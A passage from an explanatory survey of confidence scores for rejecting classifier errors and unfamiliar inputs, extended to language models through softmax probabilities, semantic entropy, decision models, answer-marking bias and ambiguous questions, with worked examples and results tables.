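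*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared many detection scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. For detecting errors on ordinary images, scores based on softmax probabilities, including MSP, were among the best on both networks. For detecting images very unlike the training data, scores based on distances and angles between features did best on the convolutional network, but other kinds of score did best on the transformer. The best detector of unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the network and the kind of shift.

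### Rejecting errors and unfamiliar inputs together

Many systems don't need to determine why a prediction is unreliable. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis define a combined task in which the system should keep correct predictions and reject both errors and predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

This changes which score looks best. The usual test for unfamiliar inputs compares them with all familiar ones, including those the classifier gets wrong. A score can therefore do better on this test by giving familiar errors higher confidence, though that makes those errors harder to reject. Xia and Bouganis found that energy, a score computed from all the logits, gained its advantage over MSP on a set of nature photographs in this way.

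Their own score, SIRC, starts from MSP and adds a second score S that is lower for unfamiliar inputs. One choice for S is the negative size of the residual, the part of the features that remains without the main directions of variation, as in CANARY. The combined score is

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(S − a))).

By default, a is three standard deviations below the mean of S on familiar data, and b is 1 divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average S, the second factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks typical inputs almost exactly as MSP does. The factor rises to 2 when S is three standard deviations below the mean and to 8.4 when S is five below. An input with an MSP of 0.98 and an S five standard deviations below the mean therefore ranks the same as one with an MSP of 0.84 and an average S.

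Xia and Bouganis tested the scores on a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into 200 ImageNet classes with a 19% error rate. The table gives averages over five training runs and, for unfamiliar inputs, also over nine datasets. The last two columns use a threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions.

| Score | AUROC, errors | AUROC, unfamiliar inputs | Errors kept | Unfamiliar inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
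| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 70% | 35% |
| SIRC with residual | 0.904 | 0.926 | 52% | 35% |

Both AUROCs measure how well a score separates errors or unfamiliar inputs from correct predictions. SIRC detects errors as well as MSP does and unfamiliar inputs slightly better than energy does. The residual alone had an AUROC of 0.476 for errors, no better than chance, so it's important that SIRC gives it little weight for typical inputs.

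Whether energy or MSP works better depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. With 10,000 familiar photographs and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, the system would keep about 1,420 wrong predictions with MSP, 1,680 with energy and 1,340 with SIRC. With 10,000 of each, it would keep about 5,320, 4,860 and 4,490. Users seldom know this proportion in advance, which favours a score that does well in both situations.

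SIRC's gain over MSP also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. On random noise, SIRC's AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.893 for MSP. On ImageNet classes that resembled the 200 known ones, both scores had an AUROC of about 0.86. On colonoscopy images, where the residual did worse than chance, SIRC's AUROC was only 0.002 below MSP's.

The combined task, as Xia and Bouganis define it, leaves out inputs from known classes whose appearance has changed. A photograph taken in fog may have unusual features, and SIRC would then lower its rank even if the classifier labelled it correctly. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, include both new classes and changes in appearance in one framework and report that their scores are more reliable than existing ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes SURE+, which combines techniques for detecting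 errors and unfamiliar inputs and aims to improve the classifier as well as the score. A user who expects both kinds of shift should test on examples of each and report the results separately, since an average could hide the rejection of many correct predictions.

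## Applying the test to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities with softmax. Each step is therefore a classification with very many classes.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability of the answer letter it outputs serves as the MSP, and the evaluator computes AUROC as before. Suppose a model answers six questions. It assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.62 to its four correct answers, and 0.83 and 0.55 to its two wrong ones. The wrong answer at 0.83 ranks below two correct answers and the one at 0.55 ranks below all four, so MSP orders 6 of the 8 pairs correctly and AUROC is 0.75. The model is overconfident, since its average MSP is 0.77 but only 67% of its answers are right, but this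 doesn't affect AUROC.

The evaluator must decide how to treat probability that falls on tokens other than the answer letters. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.62 on one question, the other letters share 0.30 and the rest of the vocabulary has 0.08. On another question, "B" has 0.64 and the other letters share 0.36, so "B" has the higher MSP. If the evaluator rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1, "A" rises to 0.67 while "B" stays at 0.64, and "A" ranks higher.

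### Fourteen chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 models fine-tuned for chat in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They used up to 6,000 questions from each of five datasets covering school science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. With two phrasings of the instructions, this came to almost 600,000 prompts. They took the MSP over the whole vocabulary at the token that gave the answer. They counted the 0.3% of responses without a recognisable answer as errors with an MSP of zero.

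The table gives averages over the datasets and phrasings for nine of the models. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
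| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

More accurate language models tended to have higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. The 523 ImageNet classifiers showed no such pattern. Even among the language models, accuracy doesn't reliably predict an individual model's AUROC, since SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the same accuracy but very different AUROCs.

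Model size correlated less strongly with AUROC, at 0.58 among the 12 models of known size. In the Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families, the largest model had a higher AUROC than the smallest. But Mixtral 8x7B did slightly worse than the smaller Mistral 7B, and Llama 3 8B did slightly better than Llama 2 70B. Plaut and colleagues suggest that extra parameters help mainly by making the model more capable in general. The maximum logit had a lower AUROC than MSP for 10 of the 12 models, much as it did in the image benchmarks.

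Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not clearly better calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and others had found that language models were well calibrated after pretraining, before any fine-tuning for chat, but the one fine-tuned model they briefly tested was poorly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information that the probabilities carry about errors but doesn't erase it. They did not test the same models before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't measure how much fine-tuning changes the ranking.

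To test whether the ranking was useful in practice, Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer when its probability of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is 1/2 for c = 1 and 2/3 for c = 2. The MSPs were too miscalibrated to use these values as thresholds, so they chose each model's threshold using 20 labelled questions.

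With c = 2, abstaining raised the score per 100 questions from 1.7 to 27.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 35.2 to 46.5 for Llama 3 70B and from 60.0 to 65.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. With c = 1, GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.3 points and Llama 3 70B gained nothing, because abstaining at that setting helps only on answers that are more likely wrong than right, and accurate models give few of those. Twenty questions were enough to improve the average score but are far too few to guarantee a low error rate.

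### Decision models

Some newer models, called decision models, return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested several of them in October 2026. They used 172 questions from Spanish medical exams and 52 patient descriptions, each with a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one. The table shows the effect of keeping only answers with a probability of at least 0.90. The exam figures are for the questions in Spanish.

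| Model and task | Accuracy on all answers | Coverage | Accuracy on kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, exam | 93.0% | 76% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, exam | 97.7% | 78% | 99.3% |
| Jev, diagnosis | 50.0% | 25% | 84.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna, diagnosis | 63.5% | 42% | 95.5% |

Jev's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.904 on the Spanish exam. This estimate is imprecise because Jev made only 12 errors, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The probabilities were well calibrated on the exam but overconfident on the diagnoses, where the error rate among answers that passed the same threshold was about ten times as high. That comparison is also rough, since only 13 diagnoses passed the threshold and two of them were wrong. The 95% upper limit on the error rate for those diagnoses is 41%.

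GPT-6 Sol, a model that writes text, was more accurate than the decision models on both tasks, but it had to state its probabilities in its answer. These probabilities are the model's own estimates, not MSPs, though they can be accurate. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated short case descriptions for which they could calculate the exact probability of each outcome. They tested eight decision models and eight text-writing models, and a text-writing model came closest to the true probabilities in each of the three subject areas. Decision models usually offered the better balance of quality and cost.

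### Withheld probabilities and written reasoning

A user can compute MSP only if the service returns token probabilities, and many services don't. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that since o1-preview, token probabilities have been unavailable for the company's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, those two models did return token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the user also required a fixed output format. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Google's service reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash similarly rejected a request for them. These posts describe particular models at particular times, and OpenAI's newer Decisions API did supply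 the option probabilities for GPT-6 Luna.

Even when token probabilities are available, the probability of the final answer can be almost useless if the model writes out its reasoning first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is nearly certain to follow, whether or not C is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) was meant to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that such reasoning strongly biased the probability of the final answer. If a model reaches C in six attempts out of ten and B in the other four, the final letter might have a probability of 0.99 every time, even though the answers differ.

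The tokens of the reasoning itself may carry more information. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scored the reasoning of five open models by the logit gaps at its tokens. AUROC for telling correct from wrong attempts at the same question ranged from 0.53 to 0.67. A similar measure for comparisons between questions ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, so the score was better at distinguishing between questions than at showing which attempt to trust.

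Length may explain part of any such result, because shorter chains of reasoning tend to be correct more often. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) tests for this with a length-removed AUROC. It subtracts each problem's average from the confidence scores and log lengths of that problem's chains. It then fits a single line across all problems to predict score from length, and computes AUROC on the residuals. If a score only reflects length, its AUROC should fall to about 0.5.

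### Free-text answers

A free-text answer has many tokens, each with its own probability. Multiplying them gives the sequence probability, the chance of generating exactly that text, which falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the sequence probability is 0.60 for 10 tokens and 0.36 for 20. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this penalty for length, but the result still depends on phrasing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" all give the same answer, and the model divides its probability among them. A sequence can therefore have a low probability because there are many ways to phrase the answer, even if their combined probability is high.

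Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a program built for this purpose.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, or simply count the answers if the service withholds probabilities.
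4. Compute the entropy over the clusters.

Suppose four of ten answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris", two are "The capital is Paris" and one is "Lyon". Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the nine answers that mean Paris lowers it to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions, with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its answer was true, with a few examples in the prompt, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.687. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

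The clustering can make a correct answer look uncertain, as it did in one case by separating answers that gave a year from answers that gave the full date. Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently, for example because the training data contained a common misconception. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods share this problem because they measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true. MSP has a similar weakness, since it can't detect an error that the model makes with high confidence.

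### Who decides what is correct

Computing AUROC requires labeling each answer correct or wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the labels come from the answer key. For free text, researchers often use an automatic measure such as ROUGE-L, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. They count the answer as correct if the overlap is above a threshold. A long answer can be marked wrong because it contains extra words, even if it is right.

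Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that errors in marking answers as correct or incorrect can favour some confidence scores over others. Errors unrelated to the score add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. If the markings and the score both depend on answer length, AUROC can be too high.

Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, 60 of each correct, and the score is higher for short answers. The score contains no information about errors, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the marking method wrongly marks half of the correct long answers as incorrect.

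| | Marked correct | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 60 | 40 |
| Long answers | 30 | 70 |

Of the 90 × 110 = 9,900 pairs, the score orders 60 × 70 = 4,200 correctly and ties on 4,500, so the measured AUROC is 0.65. Failing the same number of correct answers at random would have left the AUROC at about 0.5.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect when they compared eight uncertainty scores and seven marking methods on four models and four datasets. Length alone did about as well as serious uncertainty scores when answers were marked by word overlap, but it came last when another language model judged them. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them more closely than the other marking methods did.

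A language-model judge can introduce its own bias, particularly if the same model also helps compute the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task. Reporting the AUROC of answer length as a baseline is an easy additional check.

### Questions with several valid answers

Some questions have many correct answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. If a model divides its probability equally among five good answers, each has a probability of only 0.2. Underspecified questions can instead produce misplaced confidence. If a user asks about "the championship" without saying which one, the model may pick the wrong one and still answer with high confidence.

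*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) tested both effects with 539 questions, each written in three versions. The first version had one valid answer, the second accepted any of several, and the third lacked information needed to answer it. The only correct response to the third was to ask for clarification, which the models almost never did. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over five models. This ratio is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

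| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores in the study did worse when questions had several valid answers or were underspecified. Sequence probability lost about a quarter of its value but remained useful. Semantic entropy had almost no advantage over it in any column, because grouping answers by meaning doesn't help when the valid answers mean different things.

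Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They estimated how probable each valid answer to a question should be by counting how often Wikipedia mentions the corresponding fact. When the question asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*, this gives 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. They then tested whether uncertainty scores were higher when a model's probabilities were further from these values. Their measure is interpreted like an AUROC, and the table gives its range over six models.

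| Score | TriviaQA, one valid answer | AmbigQA*, ambiguous | MAQA*, several valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |

They also prove that no score computed only from a model's answer probabilities can solve the problem. A model that divides its probability equally between two answers may be exactly right, if both are equally valid, or badly wrong, if only one is, and its probabilities are the same in both cases.

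However, this is a different task from detecting errors. A model that always answered "Elsa" would never be wrong, yet its probabilities would be far from 67% and 33%. The near-chance results show that the scores don't measure how well a model has learned the full range of answers. The smaller losses that Goloburda and colleagues found are more relevant to deciding whether to accept a single answer.

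One possible remedy is to estimate separately whether a question is ambiguous. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a small network to do this and used its output to adjust the predicted risk of error. For example, both 256 and 21 can be valid answers to the question of how many levels Pac-Man has, depending on what counts as a level. For this question, a predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 74% risk of error, while the adjusted predictor estimated almost zero.

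The average gains were smaller. With Qwen3-14B, the adjustment raised the prediction rejection ratio of MSP (here the highest sequence probability among the sampled answers) from 0.483 to at most 0.512 on a set of ambiguous questions and from 0.738 to at most 0.771 on TriviaQA. The adjusted figures may be slightly too high, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues tuned their networks on the same questions. Before the adjustment, MSP did better than semantic entropy on both datasets.

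This approach is weak at recognising ambiguity. The network's AUROC for that task was about 0.73 on the ambiguous questions and 0.62 on TriviaQA. MSP alone reached only 0.54 to 0.57 with Llama 3.1 8B, far below its 0.96 on artificially ambiguous digits. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes comparing possible readings of the question instead of sampled answers, which takes less computation and gave an average AUROC of 0.63. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a second model to read several responses and judge whether they disagree because the question is unclear or because the first model lacks knowledge. When the researchers clarified the questions that the second model had labelled ambiguous, the first model's uncertainty fell sharply. A system that can make this distinction could ask users what they meant before deciding whether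 to reject its answer.
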